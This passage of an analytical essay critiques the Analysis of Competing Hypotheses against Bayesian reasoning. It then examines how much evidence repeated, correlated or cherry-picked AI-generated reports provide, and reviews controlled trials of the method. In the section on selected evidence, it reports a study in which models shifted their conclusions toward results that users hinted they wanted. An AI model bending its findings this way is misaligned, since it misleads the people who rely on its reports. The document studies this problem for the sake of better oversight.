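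People who agree on the meaning may still disagree on where "inconsistent" becomes "highly inconsistent", and this can change which hypothesis they prefer. In another example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items are mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A, which scores −5, and that three items are more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. The analyst with the lowest threshold for −2 gives it to all three items, scores B at −6 and prefers A. The second gives two ratings of −2 and one of −1, so B scores −5 and the hypotheses tie. The analyst with the highest threshold rates each item −1, scores B at −3 and prefers B. (The paper reports the first and last preferences the wrong way round, but the analysts disagree either way.)

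Weighting evidence for credibility does not solve this, because the weights are not probabilities either. In one of Karvetski and Mandel's cases, an investigator must decide whether a graffiti suspect is a gang member or a street artist. A background check indicates that he is probably a street artist, and an informant of unknown reliability agrees. A second informant, who is completely reliable, says he is a gang member. In their matrix, the background check scores −2 against the gang hypothesis and the first informant scores −0.5, for a total of −2.5. The reliable informant scores −4 against the street-artist hypothesis, so ACH favours the gang hypothesis.

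Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose the background check makes it 75 per cent probable that the man is a street artist, and the two informants are right 55 and 95 per cent of the time. The weak informant's report raises that probability to 79 per cent, and the reliable one's lowers it to 16 per cent, leaving an 84 per cent probability that he is a gang member.

The two methods can reach different conclusions when weak evidence accumulates. If four more informants like the weak one also called the man a street artist, the score against the gang hypothesis would reach −4.5 and ACH would switch to street artist. Under Bayes' rule, five independent informants of this quality would still leave the gang hypothesis at 70 per cent. This is a risk for anyone with many easily produced reports, because small fixed penalties can add up to more than the evidence justifies, even when the reports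 are independent.

### Base rates

The scoring does not require the analyst to consider how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence arrived. Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH therefore departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others, as in the four-tribe problem.

If all four tribes were the same size, the twelve cues would make Acanda the most probable at 36 per cent, followed by Conda at 33 per cent. With the real base rates, Acanda is the least probable. So even an analyst who judged every cue perfectly would choose the wrong tribe if she forgot how rare the Acanda are.

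Heuer told analysts to include their assumptions in the list of evidence, which would let them enter a base rate as another row. But on the basic scale a row can subtract at most 2 points, whether the hypothesis starts with a probability of 10 per cent or one in a million. This objection is strongest when good data on frequencies exist. The officer may be able to get some from past audits. An analyst asking whether a new government will start a war may have no comparable cases, and would then have to estimate the starting probability by judgment.

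### Popper and particular events

The rule that evidence can count only against a hypothesis resembles an idea of the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Heuer said that a basic principle of science is to reject hypotheses and tentatively accept those that nobody can refute. According to *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, Heuer's later co-author Pherson went further and described ACH as Popper's philosophy of science applied to intelligence.

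Mandel and colleagues object that Popper's argument concerns universal claims. Intelligence analysts usually ask about particular events, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. One piece of contrary evidence seldom rules out a claim of this kind, and direct evidence, such as inspectors finding a finished weapon, can sometimes establish it.

Most contrary evidence in intelligence is improbable under a hypothesis, which is a much weaker conflict than a logical contradiction. Such evidence counts against the hypothesis only if it is more probable under a rival hypothesis. The detained man, for example, has a job and lacks high socio-economic status, each of which is true of only 10 per cent of the Conda. Conda is still the most likely answer, because every tribe has two cues that only 10 per cent of its members would match. An analyst who rejected any hypothesis with a highly inconsistent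 item would reject all four, even though one of them must be true.

Niemoczynski makes a different criticism, that ACH treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely. In Popper's account, surviving a test does not make a hypothesis likely, because the next test may refute it. Niemoczynski regards ACH's inference as an argument from ignorance, since contrary evidence may be scarce only because nobody has found it or someone is hiding it.

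In his example, the question is whether India is secretly testing nuclear weapons. The evidence includes ambiguous seismic signals, construction at known test sites, reports of covert activity and an absence of radioactive isotopes. By his count, two items count against natural seismic activity and three against each of the other hypotheses, so natural activity ranks first under ACH. He proposes a matrix in which analysts instead rate how well each hypothesis explains each item, from 1 to 5, and add up the ratings. Concealed testing then scores highest, with 20 points, against 15 for natural activity and 11 for no testing.

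This alternative lets supporting evidence count, but "fit" is as vague as "consistency", and the matrix still contains no base rates. It could easily favor a hypothesis of concealment, which can explain both the presence and the absence of signs. The hypotheses also overlap, since India may well not have been testing if the tremors were natural.

Heuer used India's 1998 nuclear tests to defend ACH. Before the tests, US intelligence agencies reported no sign that India would test soon. Heuer argued that analysts using ACH would have listed concealed preparations as a hypothesis and asked whether they could expect to see evidence of them. So an analyst who follows all eight steps should not treat missing evidence as proof that nothing happened. But Heuer was writing after the tests, when concealment was an obvious hypothesis to add, and the sum in step 5 does not require the analyst to allow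 for evidence that somebody may have hidden.

### What defenders can reply

Supporters of ACH can answer that its purpose is to rank hypotheses, not to produce probabilities. That is a fair answer to the criticism that an inconsistency score of −3 is not a percentage, but it does not answer the objection about supporting evidence. In the example with A and B, the ranking itself is wrong, and the four-way tie is also a failure of ranking. Mandel and colleagues considered this reply and found that ACH did not significantly improve how analysts ranked the tribes.

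A ranking may also not be enough to make a decision. When fraud is the least likely explanation for a payment, the officer might let it through if the probability of fraud is 1 per cent, but not if it is 25 per cent. Heuer noted that "probably true" could mean anything from 55 to 85 per cent and asked analysts to be more specific, but they cannot work out the figure from his matrix.

Heuer called the count of minuses a rough ranking and wrote that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He thought that an analyst who disagrees with the result has probably left out something important and should go back and add it. This makes the faults of the scoring less dangerous, since a sensible analyst would notice that A has far more support than B. However, an analyst who keeps adding rows until the matrix matches her view can no longer use it to find her mistakes.

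The steps around the scoring are a better argument for ACH than the scoring itself. Few people can hold three to seven hypotheses in mind and compare every item of evidence with each of them, so writing them down is useful. Heuer also cites psychological research that found people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. An officer who considers only fraud and honest business will miss the possibility of split orders, however well she calculates. The four-tribe problem supplies all the hypotheses, so it cannot test whether ACH helps people think of them.

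The matrix also records the officer's ratings, so a colleague who disagrees can find the cell where their ratings differ and discuss that one judgment. The instructions that Dhami and colleagues reproduce require analysts to write down the assumptions behind their ratings. Without those assumptions, a colleague can't check why the officer entered a −2. Neither benefit depends on adding up only the negative scores.

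### Putting likelihoods in the matrix

Analysts can keep the rows and columns and replace the scoring. Heuer suggested that they could put a number in each cell by asking how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing one cell by another in the same row gives the likelihood ratio between their hypotheses.

Here is the officer's matrix in this form, with invented figures. She deleted the row about invoices and took the base rates from past audits of similar suppliers.

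| | Honest business | Fraud | Split orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Fourteen payments fall just below the limit | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Warehouse logs show deliveries | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| No website or listed phone number | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Product of the column | 0.0203 | 0.0011 | 0.0162 |
| **Probability** | **0.54** | **0.03** | **0.43** |

From most to least likely, the order is now honest business, split orders and fraud. ACH had ranked honest business last. The base rates cause the change. If all three hypotheses had started out equally likely, split orders would have a probability of 72 per cent, fraud 20 per cent and honest business 8 per cent, the same order as in the original matrix.

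She can still test how much the result depends on the logs. If an employee who invented a supplier would almost certainly forge deliveries too, the 0.10 in the fraud column should be 0.90. The logs then no longer help distinguish between the hypotheses, and the probability of fraud rises from 3 to 22 per cent. She also identified the logs as critical in step 6 of ACH, but that step gave her no way to calculate how much the probability would rise.

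This matrix answers the objection about supporting evidence, because a high probability in one column counts as much as a low one in another. It also defines "consistency", so although people may still disagree about whether a cell should contain 0.10 or 0.20, they are estimating the same quantity. It answers the objection based on Popper too, since evidence can lower a probability without refuting anything. Strict refutation is the special case in which a cell contains zero, which reduces the whole column to zero.

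Likelihood ratios answer the objection about base rates only if the analyst adds the first row. They still require judgment, because few analysts have frequencies for every cell, and a guess written as 0.75 can look more reliable than it is. Trying a range of values helps show whether the guess affects the decision. To multiply the rows, the analyst also has to account for dependence between pieces of evidence, which is a problem for ACH too.

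Some official guidance goes part of the way towards this. Dhami and colleagues describe a UK Defence Intelligence manual in which analysts judge how likely each item of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. They score each probability from 0 for less than 10 per cent to 4 for more than 75 per cent, then add up all the scores for each hypothesis. This method defines consistency and counts supporting evidence, but it adds scores when it should multiply probabilities. Suppose two items have probabilities of 80 and 5 per cent under one hypothesis, and 20 per cent each under another. Both products are 4 per cent, so the evidence favours neither hypothesis, but the manual's scores add up to 4 (4 + 0) for the first and 2 (1 + 1) for the second.

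Pope and Jøsang offer a more formal variant in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. An officer might assign 0.6 to the logs being genuine, 0.1 to forgery and 0.3 to uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, half of the uncertain part goes to each side, so the probability that the logs are genuine is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. A colleague with much better information might also reach 0.75 but with almost no uncertainty, and this notation shows the difference. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006) discuss how the approach could help analysts handle unreliable sources and deliberate deception.

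Calculating probabilities more carefully does not add a hypothesis that the analyst left out. The officer's three probabilities add up to one only because she assumed that one of her three explanations is true. If a manager secretly owns the supplier and overcharges for real goods, the deliveries are genuine but the company is still losing money, and no column in her matrix covers this possibility.

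## How much repeated and selected AI output is worth as evidence

The compliance officer could give each of her twelve reports its own row in a matrix and multiply the likelihoods. The result would be right only if the reports were independent and nobody had chosen them for their conclusions. AI-generated reports often meet neither condition.

### Copies and near-copies

Suppose a report that finds no fraud has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of honest payments. If the officer started with even odds, the report moves her to 3 to 1. If she then receives nine more copies and treats all ten as independent, she multiplies ten 3s together and gets odds of 59,049 to 1. The odds should still be 3 to 1, because the copies would match the first report whether or not there was fraud.

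The general rule is to judge each new item in light of the ones already counted:

combined likelihood ratio = ratio for the first item × ratio for the second item, given the first

For an exact copy, the second ratio is 1. For an independent item, it is the same as if the item had arrived alone.

ACH has a similar problem when copies of one item get separate rows. Ten copies that each score −1 against fraud total −10, while three independent items that each score −2 against honest business total only −6. Honest business wins because the analyst counted one mild item ten times. Karvetski and Mandel point out that ACH gives analysts no guidance on evidence that is not independent, and they cite a study in which users tended to rate two perfectly correlated cues as if they were separate sources.

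Exact copies are easy to spot, but a model that answers the same question twelve times will word each report differently. Suppose an AI system forms one interpretation of the payment records, which is right 75 per cent of the time. Each report repeats that interpretation 90 per cent of the time and otherwise reverses it by accident. A single report then has a 70 per cent chance of favouring "no fraud" if the payments are honest and a 30 per cent chance if they are not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

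| Reports | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with one shared interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| One favourable | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Two favourable | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Nine favourable, three unfavourable | 161 | 3.0 |

Twelve reports leave the officer almost certain what the system's interpretation was, because the accidental reversals are outnumbered. But the reports cannot establish whether that interpretation was correct. Even a thousand more reports from the same source would not raise the ratio above 3.

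### The effective number of items

Statisticians have a formula for evidence that is partly dependent. If there are n equally noisy estimates, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from how averaging reduces error. The average of n independent estimates has the variance of one estimate divided by n. A correlation of r between estimates multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an equally precise average. If r is 0, all n items count in full, and if r is 1, they count as one. A hundred items with r = 0.5 count as 100 / 50.5, or about two. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.5 a million items would still count as about two.

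The formula applies to averages of equally noisy estimates and does not convert exactly into odds. In the example of the shared interpretation, the correlation is 0.57, so the twelve reports count as about 1.6 independent ones. Raising 2.33 to that power gives odds of about 4 to 1, which is higher than the correct 3 to 1 but far closer than 161 to 1.

The correlation must also describe errors, not overall agreement, because two accurate reports agree simply by being right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates it separately for correct and incorrect items. Pooling the two groups made some models' judgments look much more correlated than others', but the difference disappeared when the groups were separated.

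### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies may not give an overseer independent evidence, because different models' errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

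Other researchers have applied the effective-number formula to AI judges, which are models that evaluate text or other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all be expected to be wrong on less than one. When the nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for independent judges of the same quality. Unanimity therefore justified odds of about 10 to 1 that the answer was right, instead of 10,000 to 1.

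*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared weaker and stronger AI judges that picked the better of two responses. The ten weaker judges were five small open-weight models, each used with two styles of prompt. The three stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, came from different companies and were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 configurations of AI judges that checked product labels for online shops.

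| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three stronger models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Larger panels do not help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes on whether an answer was right. The same judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 independent people when measured by how closely they matched the spread of opinion among human annotators.

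Some of these shared errors may come from the answer key rather than the models. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and people disagreed on many of the items, so a "wrong" answer could be a reasonable minority reading. A mistake in an answer key would also cause several accurate models to be marked wrong on the same item. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10 per cent of the answers at random and the correlation barely changed, but they did this with the ten weaker judges. Mistakes in the answer key matter more for models that are right over 90 per cent of the time, because they make up a larger share of those models' few recorded errors.

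Hossain and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.47 among the stronger models on their main test after adjusting for question difficulty, which could also cause many models to fail at once.

A more varied panel helps to some extent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with less accurate ones could raise a small panel's diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and make its majority vote slightly more accurate. More variety does not always improve accuracy, however. When Hossain and colleagues combined five weaker judges with six stronger ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but on their main test the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three best models alone (91.5 against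 93.3 per cent).

A reader also can't judge whether two reports are independent by whether they sound different. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, then checked how often the same models shared wrong answers on ten other tests. The pairs of models whose open-ended answers were most alike in meaning shared errors about as often as the least alike pairs (0.141 and 0.139, on a scale where zero means chance).

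### Asking one model again

Repeated answers from one model vary at random, but they share that model's tendencies. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that a model may consistently favor one wrong answer to a particular question. In that case, asking again helps the overseer estimate what the model usually answers, but not whether that answer is true.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course collected, with 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, OpenAI's older model gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases. That answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. A smaller model in the same family was less consistent but about equally accurate.

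Part of this consistency came from the smaller model's bias towards certain answer positions, which had nothing to do with science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, that model's majority answers fell from 50 to 29 per cent correct. The sample was small, but the result suggests a simple check for the officer, who can rearrange the documents or the choices and see whether the answer changes.

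Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them more accurate but may also make their mistakes more uniform. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by switching reasoning on and off in the same two models. On GPQA Diamond, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 77 per cent of the time with reasoning and 65 per cent without. The figure rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five tests. But the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37 to 14 per cent on average. With reasoning on, an overseer therefore has fewer errors to find, but asking the model the same question again is less likely to reveal them.

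### When agreement is informative

Agreement between different models can still be useful evidence, and is usually better evidence than agreement among one model's own answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared ways of choosing among twelve answers that a single model gave to each problem. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's most common answer was right 37 per cent of the time. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers was right 57 per cent of the time, the best result possible with those twelve answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was under three percentage points and could have been chance.

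The difference depends on how many ways there are to be wrong. Liu calculates a "shared-error floor", the share of problems on which every model gives the same wrong answer, so that no measure of agreement can reveal the mistake. In the simplest version of the model,

shared-error floor = probability that all M models are wrong × s^M

where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, chooses the most attractive wrong answer. Suppose all four models are wrong on 5 per cent of problems. If s is 0.3, they unanimously choose the same wrong answer on only 0.04 per cent. The answer to a competition problem can be any of a thousand numbers, so wrong answers scatter, and Liu observed a floor of zero on two such tests. It was 3 per cent on GPQA and 14 per cent on a broad knowledge test with ten options per question.

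The question "Was there fraud?" has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the floor is the full 5 per cent. The officer would learn more from the models' agreement if she asked each one which payments had no corresponding delivery. If several models separately name the same three invoices out of thousands, their agreement is unlikely to be chance, although it could still result from a misleading document that they all read.

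### Selected evidence

Selection can make evidence nearly worthless even when every item is genuine and independent. Suppose each report has a 70 per cent chance of favouring "no fraud" if the payments are honest and a 30 per cent chance if they are not. If the officer commissions ten reports and all ten favour "no fraud", their combined likelihood ratio is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800.

Suppose a finance manager generates fifty reports and shows her ten favourable ones. If the payments are honest, he will almost certainly have ten to show. If they are fraudulent, he can expect about fifteen favourable reports and will have at least ten 96 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.96, or 1.04. The ten reports look the same in both cases, so she has to find out how many he generated and how he chose the ten. If those ten were the only favourable reports among the fifty, the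 other forty would be strong evidence of fraud.

Yudkowsky (2007) describes this problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a blog post about a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer cannot lie but can leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. If he has enough such facts to choose from, a buyer who raises her estimate of the chance of a diamond after each one can end up believing whatever he wants. To avoid this, she has to treat his choice of facts as part of the evidence and ask how likely he would be to mention these facts, and no others, if the box were empty.

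The same reasoning applies to persuasive writing. If a model could write a convincing case for "no fraud" 98 per cent of the time when the payments are honest and 95 per cent of the time when they are not, the existence of such a case has a likelihood ratio of 1.03. The facts in it can be worth much more once the officer has checked them. For example, a signed delivery note that she traces to a real warehouse is evidence regardless of who pointed it out. If a capable model with access to all the records can find only trivial points in favour of fraud, that is some evidence against fraud, provided the model would probably have found better ones if fraud had occurred.

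Selection can also happen before any report is written, through the instructions given to the model. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave fourteen models simulated data on hospital prices before and after a merger, with a known true effect. They kept the data the same but added hints about the result the user wanted. Models shifted their conclusions towards the hints, and those most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often among the most susceptible. So if the manager asked for reports "confirming" that the payments were honest, the reports would be selected evidence even if he handed over every one, and the officer needs to see his instructions as well.

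### Opposed advocates

One remedy is to hear from someone with the opposite interest, as courts do. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, by Milgrom and Roberts, models when this works for verifiable information, which a party can withhold but cannot fake.

They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is well informed about the relevant issues and the party's interests, and reasons strategically. Suppose the officer knows that exactly twelve audits exist and that the manager wants her to find no fraud. If he shows her nine, she can assume that the other three are unfavourable, so he gains nothing by hiding them. This reasoning fails when she does not know how many reports there are, which is normal when a model can produce another one in seconds.

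If the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between interested parties is not generally enough either. Gentzkow and Kamenica, two economists who extended this work, credit Milgrom and Roberts with showing that all the information can still come out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. An advocate arguing that the business is fraudulent would want the officer to know that the delivery logs are forged, and an advocate arguing that it is honest would want her to see the goods.

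Two AI advocates can fall short of this in several ways. If both are copies of one model, they may misread the same record and miss the fact that would settle the matter. If one must argue for fraud and the other for honest business, neither gains by pointing out that staff split real orders to avoid a signature. Models can also make false statements, which the theory rules out, so the officer must be able to check their claims. If she can't, the more persuasive advocate may win whichever side is right, a risk that researchers have tested in debates with human judges.

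### What conflict between outputs reveals

If two reports reach opposite conclusions about whether there was fraud, at least one is wrong. If the officer's twelve reports split nine to three, at least a quarter of them are wrong. If the same model wrote all twelve under the same conditions, the split also shows that the model is unreliable on this question, though it does not show which side is right.

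Disagreement between answers is a good guide to where a reviewer should spend her time. Liu treats a split panel as a reason to pass a problem on for closer study. Ding found that agreement was at least weakly related to accuracy for every model and test, and that a system that stopped sampling once the answers agreed could use 60 per cent fewer samples without making more errors. Agreement was more useful for deciding how much effort a question needed than for deciding what to believe.

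When a majority vote of AI models is wrong, a dissenting model has often given the correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A vote can't pick out the others, but someone who looked up the statute could.

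Agreement among repeated AI outputs is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues on errors that a model repeats every time. Methods that detect mistakes by looking for disagreement did worse than chance on these errors, because the model's consistency made its wrong answers look reliable.

Someone who wants to delay a decision can also manufacture conflict by instructing a model to write three reports alleging fraud, just as the manager can commission nine that deny it. The officer should find out why her three dissenting reports differ from the rest. If whoever commissioned them asked for the strongest case against the supplier, their existence is only weak evidence of fraud. If all twelve had the same instructions, but those three used a bank statement that was never opened for the other nine, the disagreement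 comes down to that one document, which she can read herself.

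## Controlled trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses

People who use ACH might reach better judgments despite its faulty scoring rule. Researchers have tested this by giving the same problem to people who use ACH and people who do not.

### Early trials of confirmation bias

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ran the earliest of these trials, which the Joint Military Intelligence College published in January 2000. He gave intelligence analysts two problems, each with fewer than 20 items of evidence. According to Cheikes and colleagues, ACH helped the analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not the other. In *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), however, the Federation of American Scientists, a US group that publishes on national security, reported that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal methods.

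Cheikes and colleagues gave a larger problem to 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They were asked what caused the explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. The Navy had considered three causes: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had produced a spark, or the gun captain had planted an incendiary device. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the three causes. Those using ACH filled in a matrix as they read, rating each item against every cause. The others filled in the same matrix only after reading everything.

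Nobody has conclusively established the cause of the explosion, so the trial could not measure accuracy. It measured whether people's beliefs after one round affected their ratings of the evidence in the next. For all participants, the correlation between beliefs and later ratings was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, which is not a significant difference. Among the 12 people with no analytic experience, however, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among the experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, which is also not a significant difference.

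The result for novices is the best evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, but it comes from only seven people who used ACH and five who did not. The researchers had not planned the comparison, since they had not selected participants by experience. Their significance test treated 108 observations as independent, although each person supplied nine.

The groups also rated the evidence at different times. People without ACH rated all 60 items at the end, after they had settled on an answer, and this delay could have produced the high correlation. Cheikes and colleagues checked for this effect among the experienced analysts and found no sign of it, but they could not separate the two explanations among the novices, the only people ACH seemed to help. If timing was the cause, the useful part of ACH is rating each item before reaching a conclusion, which does not require adding up scores.

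The researchers had also arranged the evidence to test whether people would give up an early favourite. The first 30 items mostly supported the ramming error and the incendiary device. Later items contradicted both, and by the researchers' ratings friction ended with the best balance of evidence, with nine items for it and two against. Both groups still gave the most points to the ramming error. The score for friction rose by about nine points in the ACH group and fell by two in the other, but individuals varied so much that this difference could easily be chance. Participants may also have had good reasons to disagree with the researchers about what the evidence showed.

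ACH changed how people misread neutral items. Without it, they misread 78 and took 61 of them as support for a hypothesis. With it, they misread 101 but took only 53 as support. The researchers published the experiment again in 2008 with Lehner as first author, so the 2004 and 2008 papers report data from the same 24 people.

Whitesmith (2019) used a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraqi weapons to test the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches to Britain's intelligence community. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence affects each item's influence. Whitesmith calculated that her experiment had a 78 per cent chance of detecting a large effect but only a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized one, so it could have missed a useful benefit.

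Dhami and colleagues describe several other small studies. In one, Convertino and colleagues formed nine teams of three students, who all used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias still appeared, and it was stronger in teams whose members began with similar beliefs. Because every team used ACH, the study could not show whether the technique had reduced the bias. In another, Kretz and colleagues compared ACH with two other techniques among 27 junior engineers. ACH did not consistently help them think of more hypotheses, although its supporters expect this to be one of its main benefits. However, the other techniques were not designed for testing hypotheses, and some people in the comparison groups already knew ACH.

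### Accuracy in the four-tribe trial

The four-tribe problem allowed a more direct test of accuracy, because Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities. Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 UK intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience, into two groups of 25. One group received half a day of ACH training and then worked through all eight steps on paper. The other group solved the problem in any way they liked and received the training after the experiment.

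Each analyst gave a probability for each of the four tribes. The researchers measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones. The error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without.

This difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, so the result is compatible with a small benefit on this problem but not a large one. If one analyst were picked at random from each group, the one without ACH would have about a 62 per cent chance of being more accurate.

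Both groups did worse than an analyst who ignored all the evidence and answered 25 per cent for every tribe, who would have had an error of 13.5 points. They did badly mainly because their four probabilities added up to far more than 100 per cent, averaging 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without. When the same analysts judged whether the man belonged to one of the two hostile tribes or one of the two friendly ones, their two probabilities added up to about 100 per cent in both groups. People often give the parts of a possibility more probability in total than they give the whole, which psychologists call the unpacking effect, and a matrix that gives every hypothesis its own column does nothing to prevent it.

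When the researchers rescaled each analyst's figures to add up to 100 per cent, the two groups were almost equally accurate. ACH therefore did not noticeably improve or worsen the analysts' view of which tribes were more likely. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct ranking was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without.

ACH did help analysts recognise useful evidence. After judging the tribes, the analysts rated how useful each of the twelve cues was. The researchers compared these ratings with each cue's probability gain, which is how much knowing the cue raises the chance of naming the right tribe. For example, someone who knows only the tribes' sizes should guess Dengo and will be right 45 per cent of the time. Learning whether the man is under 40 raises this to 58.5 per cent, a gain of 13.5 points. The average correlation between rated usefulness and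 probability gain was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without, the largest difference between the groups.

Better ratings did not lead to better answers. In the control group, analysts who recognised the useful cues tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42). The ACH group showed almost no such relationship (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH directs analysts' attention to each piece of evidence but gives them a poor rule for combining the pieces. They had not predicted this result and want other researchers to try to replicate it.

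It may have simpler causes. Most analysts in the ACH group rated the cues fairly well, and a correlation is harder to detect when people differ little. Probability gain also measures each cue on its own. With the tribes' real sizes, the gain is zero for traditional clothing and for skin colour, because neither cue alone makes another tribe a better guess than Dengo. Yet together these two cues put Conda ahead of Dengo, so an analyst whose ratings matched probability gain perfectly could still dismiss the evidence that decides the case.

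### How the analysts used ACH

Dhami and colleagues also examined the analysts' written working. Some of the control group's notes were too brief to assess on every point, so the totals vary.

| What the analyst did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all twelve cues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the cues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on particular assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
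| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched the working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Named the correct tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough, but most left out the base rates, which its steps do not cover. The many ties are also unsurprising, because ACH can easily give all four tribes the same score.

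Only five of the 25 analysts based their choice solely on inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires. Nineteen also counted supporting evidence, which is closer to what Bayes' rule recommends. The trial therefore tested how analysts apply ACH after half a day of training, not ACH itself. This is still useful to agencies, which need to know how well a technique works when their own staff use it. In an earlier study by Trent and colleagues, army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

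Only one analyst in the ACH group applied the rating scale consistently to all the cues. Across both groups, four of the five consistent raters chose the correct tribe, compared with nine of the 29 inconsistent raters. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, a computer could easily prevent this inconsistency by using one fixed rule to turn percentages into ratings.

Nine analysts in the ACH group reached conclusions that did not match their own final matrices. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that a structured assessment leaves a traceable record that others can review, compare and revise. That argument does not depend on accuracy, but a colleague who reviewed one of the nine matrices would have been checking reasoning that did not produce the conclusion. The compliance officer's supervisor would have the same difficulty if the officer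 filled in a matrix and then decided on other grounds.

### Uncertain and repeated evidence

Real evidence seldom comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel described the evidence in their cases with phrases such as "likely" and "fairly reliable". They recruited 227 Canadian university graduates online and gave them six cases like that of the graffiti suspect, who was either a gang member or a street artist. Before seeing the cases, participants stated the probability they attached to each phrase. The researchers could then apply Bayes' rule to each person's own figures and compare the result with that person's judgment.

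The cases formed three pairs that were identical except for which hypothesis each item supported, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. The probabilities within a pair differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without. The increase with ACH was small and of borderline statistical significance, but it runs against the common view that structured methods make judgment more reliable.

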